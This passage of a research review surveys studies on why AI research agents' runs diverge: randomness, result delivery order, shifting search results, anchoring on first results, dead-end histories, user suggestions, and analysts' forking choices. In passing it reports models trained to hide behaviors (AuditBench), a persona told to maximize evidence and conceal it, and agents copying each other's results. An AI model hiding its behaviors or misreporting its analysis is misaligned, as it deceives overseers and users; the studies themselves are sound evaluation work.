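Earlier randomness caused more disagreement on average. At temperature 0.5, pairs disagreed 51% of the time when the randomness came at step 1, 37% at step 2 and 32% at step 3. Adding randomness to the update at all three steps caused no more disagreement than adding it at step 1 alone (59% in both cases).

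Queries were a partial exception. At temperature 0.5, the step at which the researchers added randomness to the query made almost no difference to the answers, although the findings still varied more when they added it early. At temperature 1, adding it early did affect the answers more than adding it late.

Randomness in the update had the largest effect overall. Pairs of runs disagreed about 45% of the time on average across the six conditions in its row, compared with about 40% for the summary and for the query. That gap is small for an experiment with 20 questions, because a single question whose runs went from always agreeing to always disagreeing would produce it. The researchers also report no condition with every part at temperature 0, so some of the disagreement in the last column may not come from the randomness they added.

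They then tried to reduce the variation in a larger model, hosted on a company's servers, on 20 questions from another benchmark. Lowering the temperature didn't help. Two runs gave different answers 70% of the time at temperature 0 and 62% at temperature 1.

So they changed the scaffold instead. The agent had to write its summaries and updates in a fixed format. An update, for example, had to list established facts, open questions, next searches and any contradictions. In the early steps, the agent also drafted several sets of queries and sent only the queries that appeared in every set. If none did, it sent the first set.

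Together, these changes reduced the average total variance of answers, findings and citations from 0.69 to 0.47. The paper reports this drop of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1 as a 22% reduction, but it is about 32% of the original value. Two runs still gave different answers 38% of the time, down from 62%. Accuracy rose from 24% to 36%. The fixed format reduced variance more than the query rule did, lowering the average to 0.56 on its own, compared with 0.62 for the query rule alone.

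Keeping only the queries that every draft contains could make an agent consistently wrong. Suppose the agent investigating the outage proposes searching the deployment log in every draft and the network log in 30% of them. With three drafts, all three would include the network log only 2.7% of the time. Its runs would agree more often because nearly all of them would miss the decisive record. Accuracy improved in the experiment, but 20 questions are too few to tell how often this problem would arise.

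### Search or reasoning

Gupta and colleagues found that runs most often differ first in their searches. Zhai and colleagues found that randomness in the update, where the agent reasons about what it has found, has the largest effect on the outcome. Both could be true of the same agent, because the first difference between runs need not be the one that changes the outcome most.

Suppose two runs on the outage begin with different searches, but the agent opens the network log in both. In one run it reads the decisive line as a fault, and in the other as routine noise. The conclusions differ because of how the agent interpreted that line, since the different searches had no effect on which log lines it saw. A comparison of the trajectories would still classify the runs as separating at the search step, because the searches differed first.

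The two studies also separate searching from reasoning in different ways. The update often determines what the agent looks for next. If randomness in the update leads to a different query, Zhai and colleagues count the effect under the update, while Gupta and colleagues may count it under searching if the written reasoning stays similar enough. Gupta and colleagues also compare the reasoning after a search only when the searches match, so they miss any difference in reasoning that follows a difference in searching. The agents' tasks also differed, with one searching a company's documentation and the other browsing websites.

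A more direct test would start from a recorded run and repeat a single step. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) proposes having the unchanged agent choose again at that step, to see how much the outcome depends on the choice. It distinguishes the step's direct effect from its total effect, which includes its influence on later choices. Sorting the logs by date, for example, has no direct bearing on what caused an outage, but it could have a large total effect if it leads the agent to open the deployment log first and stop there.

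### Changing only the order in which results arrive

When an agent sends several searches at once, the results come back at different times, depending on how busy the servers are. Some scaffolds let the agent act on the first results while it waits for the rest. Two runs can then separate because different results arrive first, even if the model always gives the same output for the same input.

*The Scheduler Is a Hidden Retriever* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) isolated this effect using questions that require several documents. For each question, the agent received a packet of six documents that lacked one of the necessary ones. It could find the missing document by searching a fixed collection, where the same query always returned the same five documents. The agent received each packet in eight different orders, with two runs per order. It had to decide whether to search, and for what,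 either after two documents had arrived or after all six.

The researchers measured disagreement between two runs as the share of retrieved documents that only one run had retrieved. Runs with the same delivery order also disagree somewhat, so the researchers subtracted that disagreement from the disagreement between runs with different orders. The result should be about zero if the order makes no difference.

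When the agent decided after two documents, the disagreement exceeded that between ordinary repeats by 11.6 to 23.8 percentage points across two models and four sets of questions. In a further test with GPT-5.6, the excess was 24.4 points. The excess was small when the agent waited for all six documents. On one set of questions, fixing the order of the first two documents barely changed the excess (21.7 points with a fixed order, 21.6 without). The effect therefore came mainly from which documents the agent had when it decided, rather than the order in which it read them.

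In one example, the agent had to compare the dates on which two film directors died. In one run, a page naming one of them, K. Subash, arrived early, so the agent used its only search to find his biography and got the date. In the other run, the page arrived late, and the agent had already used its search to find out who the director was. The agent learned his name in both runs, but it found the date and answered correctly only in the first.

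Retrieving different documents sometimes still led to the same answer. On questions that compare two people or things, DeepSeek V4 Flash gave different answers in 32.6% of pairs with the same delivery order and 35.2% of pairs with different orders. On questions that follow a single chain of facts, it gave different answers in 14.4% of pairs with the same order and 26.6% of pairs with different orders.

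The order still had an effect after all six documents had arrived. When Ren and colleagues recorded what the agent would search for next, the documents that search would have retrieved differed by 5.5 to 14.7 points more than in ordinary repeats. By then, the agent's notes and the results of its first search could differ between runs, which may explain the gap even if the agent wasn't sticking to a wrong lead.

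In another test, GPT-5.6 could search again once everything had arrived. When it made its first decision early, the documents it retrieved over the whole run differed by 10.4 points more than in ordinary repeats, compared with 2.4 points when it waited. Deciding early also gave slightly more accurate answers (43.6%, against 40.9%), so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have chosen the less consistent version. The agent may have been more accurate because it searched more, averaging 1.54 searches per run instead of 1.13.

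When the agent could search only once, waiting was usually at least as accurate as searching early, and sometimes far more accurate. A wasted early search does more damage when the agent cannot make another. On the comparison questions, waiting raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 59.5% to 89.8%.

Ren and colleagues developed Confluent Evidence Acquisition, a method meant to remove the effect of delivery order without making the agent wait for every document. It divides a question into subquestions and assigns each document to one of them. The agent starts on a subquestion once all its documents have arrived. If two subquestions both need the only remaining search, a priority fixed in advance decides which one gets it.

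Without that priority, the search went to whichever subquestion requested it first, and both often needed it. Disagreement then rose by 21.6 points, even though the queries had stayed stable. With the full method, the excess disagreement on comparison questions fell from 21.5 points to −0.2 for DeepSeek, and from 24.4 to −0.7 for GPT-5.6. The small negative values mean that changing the order caused no more disagreement than repeating the same order.

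Ren and colleagues also prove that, under their method, delivery order cannot affect the probabilities of different outcomes. The proof assumes that the plan does not depend on delivery order, that the search tool always returns the same results for the same query, and that the model's responses depend only on the request it receives. Runs with the same delivery order can still differ.

GPT-5.6 finished only 3.1% sooner than when the same program waited for every document. When the model wrote its own plans, it also treated most questions as a single chain (62, 95 and 92 out of 100 on three benchmarks). The method has only one part to work on for those questions, so it waits for all the documents anyway.

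### Search engines that change their results

These experiments kept the available documents fixed, or nearly so. On the open web, the same query can return different pages each time. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) repeated 100 Google queries almost immediately and after a week. In the immediate repeat, an average of 7.67 of the top ten results were the same, and 5.64 were in the same position. After a week, those averages were 6.01 and 2.93. The first result had changed for 12 queries in the immediate repeat and for 23 after a week.

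The differences grow over longer periods. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) compared the top three results for 2,000 questions from each of two benchmarks on two dates about three months apart. Of all the pages that appeared on either date, an average of 47% appeared on both for one benchmark and 40% for the other. The overall quality of the evidence changed less than the list of pages. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) found an 18% overlap between the sources Google's AI Overviews used about two months apart, but the topics they covered stayed largely the same, so a new set of pages may support the same conclusion.

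Changes in search results can set off path dependence if a new first result leads the agent to a different second search, but the changes are not themselves path dependence. The two are hard to separate when live runs are compared. Shao and colleagues found that two runs of a GPT-4.1 agent gave different final answers to 29.3% of 300 questions, and some of that variation may have come from the agent's search tools.

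*When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) notes that companies can change their search services without notice, so researchers who rely on them cannot guarantee an exact repeat of a run. It recommends running all the agents in a comparison within a short period and, where possible, publishing the search results they received. But saved results only cover queries that an earlier run sent, so a new run that words its search differently needs a fixed collection that the agent can search freely, like the one Ren and colleagues used.

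## How early leads, dead ends and first hypotheses affect later search

An agent can recover from a bad start by dropping a misleading lead once the evidence contradicts it. Recorded runs don't reliably show how often agents do this, because an agent that keeps following a lead may have good reason to. Some researchers have therefore planted misleading leads and observed what the agent did next.

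### Small archives with known answers

Xiao and Yu planted three kinds of lead: a misleading first search result, a history of failed work and a wrong suggestion from the user. Their program generated 1,000 small document collections, or worlds, about invented people and events, so the models could not know the answers from training. Each world has 19 to 29 documents, most of them under 20 words long. The agent can run a keyword search, which returns up to three titles with short snippets, or open a document to read all of it. Xiao and Yu tested ten models from five companies.

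In one world, the agent has to find out who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. Three of the world's 20 documents name Ines Ashdown, the correct answer, two name Maren Morrow, and the rest are irrelevant. The first search always returns one document naming Ashdown, one naming Morrow and one irrelevant document. The Morrow document is at the top in half of the runs and the Ashdown document in the other half, with nothing else changed. The agent has three tool calls, enough to search once and open both documents. Claude Haiku 4.5 did that in one run, then reported that the sources conflicted and didn't choose between them.

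### The first search result

Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information received. Xiao and Yu measured it as the increase in wrong answers when the document supporting the wrong answer came first. In nine of the ten models, the increase ranged from 7.6 percentage points for GLM-5 to 66 points for MiniMax M2.5. For the tenth, Claude Fable 5, too many responses were missing to tell whether the effect was positive or negative. GLM-5's increase was small partly because it declined to choose an answer in 89% of runs.

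When the prompt contained all five relevant documents and the agent had no tools, only Qwen3-Next showed a detectable effect of order (7.5 points).

This doesn't necessarily mean that searching makes a model more biased. With all five documents, the agent can see that three support Ashdown and two support Morrow. After it searches once and opens two documents, it has one supporting each. It has to break the tie, and trusting the top result is not absurd, since search engines try to put the best result first. The experiment shows that order matters a great deal when an agent has seen little of the evidence, as is usual early in a search.

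Models also went wrong at different points. When the Morrow document came first, Claude Opus 5 opened the Ashdown document in only 58 of 200 runs. It never chose Morrow in those 58 runs, but it did in 43% of the other 142. MiniMax opened the Ashdown document in 181 runs and still chose Morrow in 66% of them.

The size of the effect depends on details of the test. For Opus 5, the effect was 26 points in the final version, but 7 and 36 points in two earlier versions, which limited tool calls and built the first page of results differently. The figures show that the first result matters, but they are not fixed properties of each model.

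### Ten steps down a dead end

People often persist with a failing plan because they have already put effort into it, which psychologists call the sunk cost effect. To look for a similar effect in agents, Xiao and Yu used multi-step questions. One question was which organization the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. The correct chain of documents leads through a delegation to its leader, Dagny Hollman, and then to Cobalt Laboratories. Another chain starts with the organizing committee and leads to a company unrelated to the answer.

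The researchers gave the agent a history of ten searches along the wrong chain, as if it had already made them, and told it to continue. They counted a change of strategy if any later search returned mostly documents from the right chain. A long history might distract the agent whatever it contains, so they also tested an equally long history of irrelevant searches.

With no history, every model switched to the right route in every run. With the irrelevant history, Qwen3-Next switched in 87% of runs, and the other models still switched in all of them. With the dead-end history, Qwen3-Next switched in 23.5% of runs, a further drop of 63.5 percentage points due to the content of the history rather than its length. The drop due to content was 3.6 to 17.4 points for seven other models and zero for MiniMax. Fable 5 was not tested because its safety filter blocks fabricated tool histories.

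The sunk cost effect in humans depends partly on feeling responsible for one's own earlier choices. But when the researchers described the same ten steps as either the agent's own work or a previous assistant's, they detected no difference in any model. The dead-end text may make related searches more likely, whoever wrote it. If so, giving a new agent the notes from a failed run could lead it into the same dead end.

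In a further test, the agents did the unproductive work themselves. The search tool favored the wrong chain for the first five searches and then worked normally. Many runs ended before a sixth search. Qwen3-Next reached a sixth search in only 25 of 200 runs, but it switched to the right chain in 24 of those 25. Its main problem in this test was stopping too soon, although it may have kept searching only in runs where it already had doubts.

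### A wrong suggestion from the user

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for or favor evidence that supports what one already believes. In the worlds that test for it, three documents support each of two answers. In one world, the question is who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. Records from the time name the correct author, Dagny Vantiel, while later records name Maren Corvane. In some runs the user only asks the question. In others the user adds that they think it was Corvane but aren't sure, and asks the agent to check.

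The wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by more than 40 points for the two GPT-5.6 models, Luna and Sol. The researchers detected no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5, and they excluded Fable 5 because of missing responses. The table covers the six models that lost accuracy. "Counter-evidence" means documents that support the correct answer, and the arrows show the change from results with no suggestion to results with the wrong suggestion. The last column shows the effect of also instructing the models to search for evidence against the leading hypothesis.

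| Model | Accuracy lost (points) | Search returned counter-evidence | Agent opened it | Wrong answer after opening it | Effect of instruction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 76% → 21% | 76% → 21% | 19% → 12% | +30.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 76% → 35% | 76% → 33% | 1% → 0% | +40.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 76% → 66% | 58% → 26% | 2% → 6% | +23.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 76% → 75% | 75% → 68% | 23% → 45% | −10.5 |
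| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 76% → 75% | 76% → 74% | 1% → 25% | +30.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 75% → 75% | 75% → 74% | 5% → 18% | not tested |

Luna and Sol mostly failed to retrieve the counter-evidence. The suggested name appeared in 79% of Luna's searches, compared with 14% when the user made no suggestion. A keyword search for "Maren Corvane" favors documents that mention Corvane, so repeating the user's words can hide the evidence for Vantiel even if the model is not biased toward the user's answer.

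Qwen3-Next usually retrieved the counter-evidence but often didn't open it. GLM-5, Haiku and MiniMax usually opened it, but still gave the wrong answer more often than they did without the suggestion.

Some of this may be deference to the user rather than confirmation bias. When the agents stated their own hypothesis before searching, accuracy changed by less than 10 points in every model, and the change was detectable in only one. A correct suggestion from the user raised accuracy by 2 to 30.5 points, so following the user's lead is a good strategy when the user is usually right.

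### Instructions to look for counter-evidence

Telling an agent to look for counter-evidence is an obvious remedy when it never retrieves any, and it worked for Luna and Sol. GLM-5 also improved by 30 points, even though it opened counter-evidence only slightly more often, so the instruction probably changed how it used what it read. MiniMax opened more counter-evidence but became less accurate, and a developer who checked only whether it had opened both sides would have mistaken that for an improvement.

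A second instruction told the agent to open at least one source for each candidate answer it had seen. Luna gained 16.5 points, less than with the first instruction, perhaps because an agent that has seen only Corvane's name has only one candidate to read about. Qwen3-Next gained only 1.5 points, and MiniMax lost 12.5. These exploratory tests covered six models and don't support a general rule about which instruction to use.

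*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested similar instructions with a game based on a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Wason. Wason showed people the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to discover the rule behind them by proposing other sets of three. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who guesses "numbers that go up by two" and tries 8-10-12 will get a yes, but both rules allow that set, so the answer doesn't show which one is right. Trying 1-2-3 does, because it fits the actual rule but not the guess.

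The researchers gave eleven model configurations up to 45 turns to find each hidden rule. All eleven proposed more sets that fitted their current guess than sets that broke it. One instruction was to reverse some property of the previous example. Another was to find two rules, one for the sets that fit and one for those that don't. These instructions raised the average success rate from 42% to 56% among the six configurations that reason at length before answering, but had mixed results for the other five.

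But testing cases that fit a hypothesis is not always a bias. If the true rule is narrower than the guess, a case that fits the guess can break the rule and so refute the guess. The hidden rules in this game are generally broad, which makes testing such cases look like a worse strategy than it may be elsewhere. In the outage example, an agent that suspects the deployment is right to open the deployment log, because the log might show that the new version never reached the machines that failed.

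Fewer confirming tests also can't fully explain success. With long reasoning switched on, Qwen3-32B found the rule in 41% of games, up from 33% without it, even though a smaller share of its tests went against its guess.

An agent can also miss the answer because all its hypotheses leave out the same thing, however hard it tries to choose between them. In *Learning to Outgrow a Theory*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove this for a simple case with two possible experiments. The agent's theories disagree about the first experiment, but they all predict an average result of zero for the second. If the agent always picks the experiment that best separates its theories, it will repeat the first one forever. If the true average for the second is not zero, it will never find out. Similarly, an agent only trying to decide which part of a deployment caused an outage has no reason to open the network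 log. To find the missing possibility, it sometimes has to run a test for which all its hypotheses predict the same result.

### Evidence the agent collects but does not use

In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which useful evidence was easy to get. They simulated organisms with 20 interacting genes, three external signals and three measurable traits. Each sick organism has one hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. The agent can run up to 31 experiments, in which it raises, lowers or blocks genes or turns on signals to see how the traits respond. It has to name the fault before it can try a treatment.

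The agents were better at treating the organisms than at explaining what was wrong with them. Claude Opus 4.6 restored all 20 organisms of medium difficulty to health but named the correct fault in only 55% of them. A treatment can work without a correct diagnosis because changing a gene further down the chain can compensate for a fault elsewhere.

Because the researchers could simulate any fault, they knew which experiments would distinguish the true fault from others with the same initial symptoms. In 43 of the 60 organisms, an experiment could rule out at least one rival fault. The seven models ran at least one of these experiments in 91% of their runs on those organisms, but their diagnosis was right in only 30% of those runs. They typically ran another 16 experiments after the first of these, so they had time to act on the result.

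The 91% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because an agent that picked 20 experiments at random would run at least one discriminating experiment about 99% of the time. About 19% of the available experiments were discriminating, compared with 24% of those the agents chose, so the agents did only slightly better than chance. One discriminating experiment also may not settle the question, because organisms with rival faults had 2.3 of them on average, and an experiment can rule out one rival but not another.

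In one run, the agent tested gene G008 in three ways. Each result fitted the true fault better than it fitted G008, but 14 experiments later the agent blamed G008 anyway. None of its single-gene tests before the diagnosis met the researchers' threshold for telling the two faults apart, so the evidence against G008 was only suggestive. The agent ran a decisive test later, when it could no longer change its diagnosis. One trait measured 0.60, but it should have measured 0.79 if G008 had been at fault.

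Gogleva and colleagues gave every model the same experimental records, one for each of the 43 organisms, to test reasoning about evidence separately from gathering it. All but one of the records came from Opus 4.6's runs. The table shows how often each model identified the fault after its own investigation, and then from the shared record with increasing amounts of help.

| Model | Own investigation | Shared record | Shared record, two possible faults named | Predictions for both faults added |
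|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 58% | 65% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 47% | 58% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 49% | 70% | 95% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26% | 77% | 53% | 88% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16% | 51% | 51% | 95% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12% | 42% | 56% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 37% | 74% | 98% |

With the shared record, the range narrowed from 9–58% to 37–77%, and the average rose from 28% to 52%. Much of the difference between the models therefore seems to come from the evidence they collect, but even with a good record they were wrong about half the time.

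The shared record also leaves out the agent's earlier guesses, so some of the improvement could come from reading the evidence without them. Opus's scores are a rough check on this, because almost all the records were its own. It scored 58% both times, which suggests that its earlier guesses were not lowering its score. But with only 43 organisms, the comparison could have missed a moderate effect.

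The last two columns indicate that the models could compare a prediction with a result but had trouble working out the prediction. When the researchers named two possible faults and gave the results to expect from each, the models were nearly always right, although they still had to find the decisive experiment in the record. Without the predictions, their accuracy fell to between 51% and 74%, where guessing would give 50%. Qwen 3.5 doesn't fit this explanation neatly. It did better on the open question than when it had only two faults to choose from, so the form of the question must matter too.

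### Testing a cause in both directions

The agents that found the true fault had usually tested the faulty gene or signal in opposite directions, for instance by raising a gene's activity in one experiment and blocking it in another. Agents diagnosed the fault correctly in 71% of the runs where they did this, 4% of those where they tested the true cause in only one direction, and none of those where they never tested it. The three groups of runs ranked in the same order for all seven models.

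A likely reason is that the two tests together can show more than either alone. If a gene is stuck at high activity, raising its activity further should do little, while blocking it should change the traits. If a gene only responds to the fault, its activity can more often be raised as well as lowered. An agent that blocks a gene, sees the traits improve and stops may therefore have found a treatment but not the cause.

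Agents may also have tested a gene more thoroughly because they already had good reason to suspect it. A simple program that blocked and raised every gene in turn diagnosed only 10% of the medium-difficulty organisms, so an agent has to work out what the contrasts imply as well as collect them.

### Leads supplied by tools

The tools an agent uses can also supply an early lead. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have hidden behaviors, such as agreeing with users who are wrong, and to avoid admitting to them. An investigating agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool set.

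In one condition, the agent could read summaries of 50 conversations that an automated auditing program called Petri had already held with the model. The agent's success rate was 30.9% with access to the summaries and 35.5% without. When it read them, it questioned the model about a third as often. In half of the runs where it read them, the agent used its questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself, which it almost never considered otherwise.

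The summaries changed what the agent found more than how much it found. It identified the tendency to agree with mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs with the summaries and 17 without. But it succeeded less often on a model that secretly put animal welfare first, in 37 runs with the summaries and 60 without. Petri's default conversations focus on a fairly narrow range of situations, many involving sabotage, and the agent's attention narrowed too.

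Another tool altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest. The altered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its effort on these false leads. The agent's success rate fell to 22.3%. Giving an agent more information at the start can therefore make it less likely to find the answer.

### Toy worlds and real investigations

The experiments with planted leads show cause and effect well, but they are very different from ordinary research. Real documents are longer than 20 words and differ in how trustworthy they are. A real search engine's top result is often the best one, and a user's suspicion often reflects knowledge the agent lacks. With more tool calls, the agents might also have recovered from a bad start. On the other hand, real investigations have more leads that can distract an agent, and the evidence it needs may not be available.

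Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to practice, much like the outage example, in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*. They gave six openly available models alerts from 300 faults in two cloud software systems. The best model included the correct cause among its top three guesses 36% of the time on the easier system and 9% on the harder one.

Another model, GPT-5, read about 3,000 records of the diagnoses and labeled the errors in reasoning. Fixing on one hypothesis too early and failing to revise a contradicted claim were among the clearest signs of a wrong answer. Diagnoses in which GPT-5 found either error were at most slightly more than half as likely to be right. This is only a correlation, and hard faults could cause both the poor reasoning and the wrong answer, but the reasoning itself may also contribute. Accuracy often rose when the researchers withheld alerts about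 calls between services, because the models tended to follow those calls and neglect other connections, such as which machine a service ran on.

Keeping a first suspicion from most of the investigators can limit its influence. In *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), a study of faults in vehicle software, one agent checks the cause that the human reporter suspects, while the others work from a description of what happened. This makes use of the reporter's knowledge without letting it influence every agent. The method still needs testing in live investigations.

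*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) analyzed more than 25,000 runs of AI agents doing scientific work in eight fields. The agent obtained a result but didn't use it in 68% of the records, and it revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26%. A language model labeled the records, and leaving a result unused is sometimes harmless. Agents ignored results most often in routine procedures (82%), where there may be little to reconsider, but they also did so in 60% of the records from tasks that required them to form and test hypotheses.

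The same researchers inserted steps from earlier runs into an agent's history, much as Xiao and Yu did. In routine tasks, one or two steps from a successful run improved results, and steps from a failed run did little harm. In harder tasks, such as identifying a molecule from its spectra, the agent improved only when its history contained nearly all of a successful run. An early lead matters less if the agent is likely to go wrong later.

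Agents may do better if they have to record what they believe and why. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), a research agent that only planned its work never wrote down a belief and then updated it against the evidence. Under a protocol that tied every change of belief to specific evidence, it reversed some of its initial judgments, in both directions.

Sometimes an agent has its first hypothesis before the search begins, because its model learned an answer in training. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, edited the data behind 18 questions about individual cells, either removing the evidence for the correct answer or reversing it. In one run, the agent noticed that the gene it needed was missing from the data and named it anyway. Claude agents answered 95% of the original questions correctly, and 83% with no data at all. They gave the right answer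 and also responded properly to both kinds of edit only 41% of the time.

The agents were supposed to report what the data showed, although it can be sensible to keep a well-established fact when one dataset contradicts it, since the dataset may be faulty. On ten of the questions, hiding the gene names raised the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence from 58% to 93%, so the agents could usually read the data correctly when they had no remembered answer. A first hypothesis that comes from memory does not make runs diverge, because every run of a model starts with the same memories. The runs may therefore agree on an answer that the data don't support.

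## When agents analyse the same data and reach different conclusions

If every run starts with the same dataset, a failure to open the right file can no longer explain why runs disagree. But the agent still has to decide which records to drop, how to measure what it is studying and which statistical method to use. Each choice can be reasonable, and together they can reverse the conclusion. Most real research questions also have no known answer to show which run was right.

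### The garden of forking paths

The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken named this problem the garden of forking paths in 2013. Suppose a researcher looks at some data, picks a sensible comparison and runs a single test. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real effect. The usual calculation assumes that the researcher would have run the same test whatever the data looked like. If different data would have led the researcher to a different test, false alarms can be more common than the p-value implies, even though the researcher ran only one test and acted honestly.

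In this literature, a fork is a choice with two or more defensible options, and a specification is one complete path through the forks. An agent that tries one specification, looks at the result and then picks the next is path dependent in this report's sense, even though it has access to all the evidence throughout.

Researchers have measured how much analysts' choices affect results by giving many human teams the same data. In the best-known example, 29 teams tested whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do and 9 did not, as Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) recount in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*. In another study, 73 teams examined the effect of immigration on support for the welfare state and disagreed even about its direction. The organizers tried to trace the disagreement to particular decisions, but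 95.2% of the variance remained unexplained, as Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) note in *ForkSCOPE*.

In a third study, 164 finance teams answered six questions about the same market. Their estimates varied about as much as the standard error of a single estimate, the typical error from using a limited sample. Studies like this are rare because they take so much work. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) estimates that the finance study took about 27 person-years. The paper's own version, which used AI agents, took about 25 hours and cost $1,558.

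### 150 agents and one fund

Gao and Xiao gave 150 Claude Code agents the same 2015–2024 record of trades and price quotes for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. Of these agents, 100 used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 used Claude Opus 4.6. For each of six features of the market, each agent had to propose a measure and estimate its average change per year. The researchers kept the agents in separate containers because agents in trial runs had found and copied each other's results.

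The table gives the median estimate and the interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the estimates. The last two columns show which choice explained the most variance for each question, and how much it explained.

| Question | Median (% per year) | Interquartile range | Most important choice | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.06 | 2.43 | Absolute or signed values | 17% |
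| Quoted gap between buying and selling prices | −6.21 | 0.43 | Logarithms or original units | 88% |
| Gap that dealers actually earned | 4.75 | 5.28 | How to weight trades | 14% |
| Trading volume | 5.84 | 10.69 | Dollars or number of shares | 95% |
| Volatility | 3.08 | 0.54 | Logarithms or original units | 21% |
| Effect of a trade on the price | −10.31 | 10.34 | Type of measure | 62% |

Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it rose 6.1% a year, and agents that measured it in shares found that it fell 4.6% a year. Both can be right, because the price of SPY rose over the decade, so fewer shares could change hands for more money. The interquartile range of about 10.7 points is the distance between the two groups, and within either group it was at most 0.25. All 150 estimates were statistically significant, so a reader couldn't tell from an estimate's significance that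 other agents had found the opposite.

The disagreement on market efficiency is harder to attribute to a vague question. Many agents measured efficiency by autocorrelation, the extent to which one price change predicts the next. Those that used its absolute size found an increase of 1.6% a year, while those that kept its sign found a decrease of 0.6%.

Much of the spread came from differences between the two models. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation, while all of the Opus agents used the variance ratio. Someone who reruns only one model will therefore miss part of the disagreement. When the researchers gave the same task to 35 agents based on OpenAI's Codex, 34 of them measured volume in shares, and the interquartile range fell from 10.7 points to 1.7. The Codex agents agreed more because they tended to make the same choice, not because they had better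 evidence about volume.

Human teams used a wider range of methods than the agents did. All 150 Claude agents fitted a trend line, while 58% of the human finance teams calculated relative changes, which no agent did. Gao and Xiao suggest that the wording of the agents' instructions may have favored a trend line, and the humans also analyzed a different market. In *AI “Errors”*, Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) made a closer comparison by giving AI models the human teams' task. Donovan (2026), commenting on that paper, says the AI estimates were more tightly clustered than the human ones but were based on different default choices. Agreement among agents may therefore reflect habits that human experts don't share.

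### Variation between runs and steering by the user

Two reports can disagree because the agent happened to make different choices under the same instructions (run-to-run variance) or because the users asked in different ways (steering). Bertran and colleagues separated the two by repeating the analysis many times for each combination of model and instructions.

The study used the soccer data, data from a randomized trial of whether AI assistance makes programming tasks take longer, and a survey used to test whether people who watch more TV news hold policy views closer to their stated ideology. Each agent had to estimate a quantity defined in advance, so agents could not disagree by choosing different quantities, as those who counted dollars and those who counted shares did. The study combined four models with five personas, which are descriptions of the analyst's attitude in the instructions.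 An AI auditor read the full transcript of each of the 4,946 runs and passed 3,303 of them.

Even among runs that passed, estimates on the TV news question ranged from negative to positive. The runs differed in how many other variables they controlled for, how they calculated standard errors and whether they combined different election years. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (Cui and Alexander, 2026) found that identical requests can produce different results even when a model writes the analysis code in one go, so this kind of variation can occur without a long investigation.

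The persona also had a large effect. From the most skeptical persona to the most confirmation-seeking one, the share of runs supporting the hypothesis rose by 34 percentage points on the TV news question and 66 points on the programming question. But the confirmation-seeking persona's instructions were extreme, telling the agent to maximize the evidence for the hypothesis by any means and not to mention this in the report. A persona that merely expected the hypothesis to be true produced results only modestly different from those of the skeptical one. These increases therefore show how far a determined user can push an agent, not the effect of a slightly leading question.

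A user's leading instructions can also make an agent look more consistent. If they raise support for a hypothesis from 50% of runs to 95%, two runs will disagree about 10% of the time instead of 50%. Getting the same answer from a rerun with the same instructions therefore doesn't show how much the instructions affected it.

### How an assigned belief changes the path

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) found larger effects from belief alone. They chose four disputed questions, including whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state and whether coffee is good for health. For each question, they wrote two opposing personas, each with a short statement of belief. They gave every agent the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously, and told none to look for a particular result.

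Each agent worked in ten rounds. In each round, it fitted ten specifications and looked at all the results so far before choosing the next ten. After 100 specifications, it picked one to report. Twenty agents did this for each persona, so the researchers could follow how the two groups diverged.

In the first round, the two personas got nearly identical results on all four questions. The gap between them grew steadily over the following rounds, and again when the agents chose which result to report. On immigration, two agents with opposite beliefs both began by finding a small negative association between immigration and support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent took this as evidence that immigration reduces support. The pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and adjusted for them next. Adjusting for such differences and reporting the simpler result are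 both standard practice, but each agent questioned only the findings it didn't expect.

The estimates also depended on how immigration was measured. Specifications based on the number of immigrants already in a country mostly gave negative estimates, while those based on new arrivals tended to give positive ones. The pro-immigration agents used new arrivals more often. By the end, the two personas' average estimates differed by 0.020, compared with 0.028 between human teams with opposing views on immigration.

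This seems to conflict with the modest effect of belief that Bertran and colleagues found. A likely reason is that Miao and colleagues required every agent to fit 100 specifications and report one, so even a slight preference had many chances to affect the result. The gap they found persisted when they fixed the quantity to be estimated, so a looser question doesn't explain it. The two studies also used different measures, as one counted verdicts and the other averaged estimates.

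### Recovering the choices from the code

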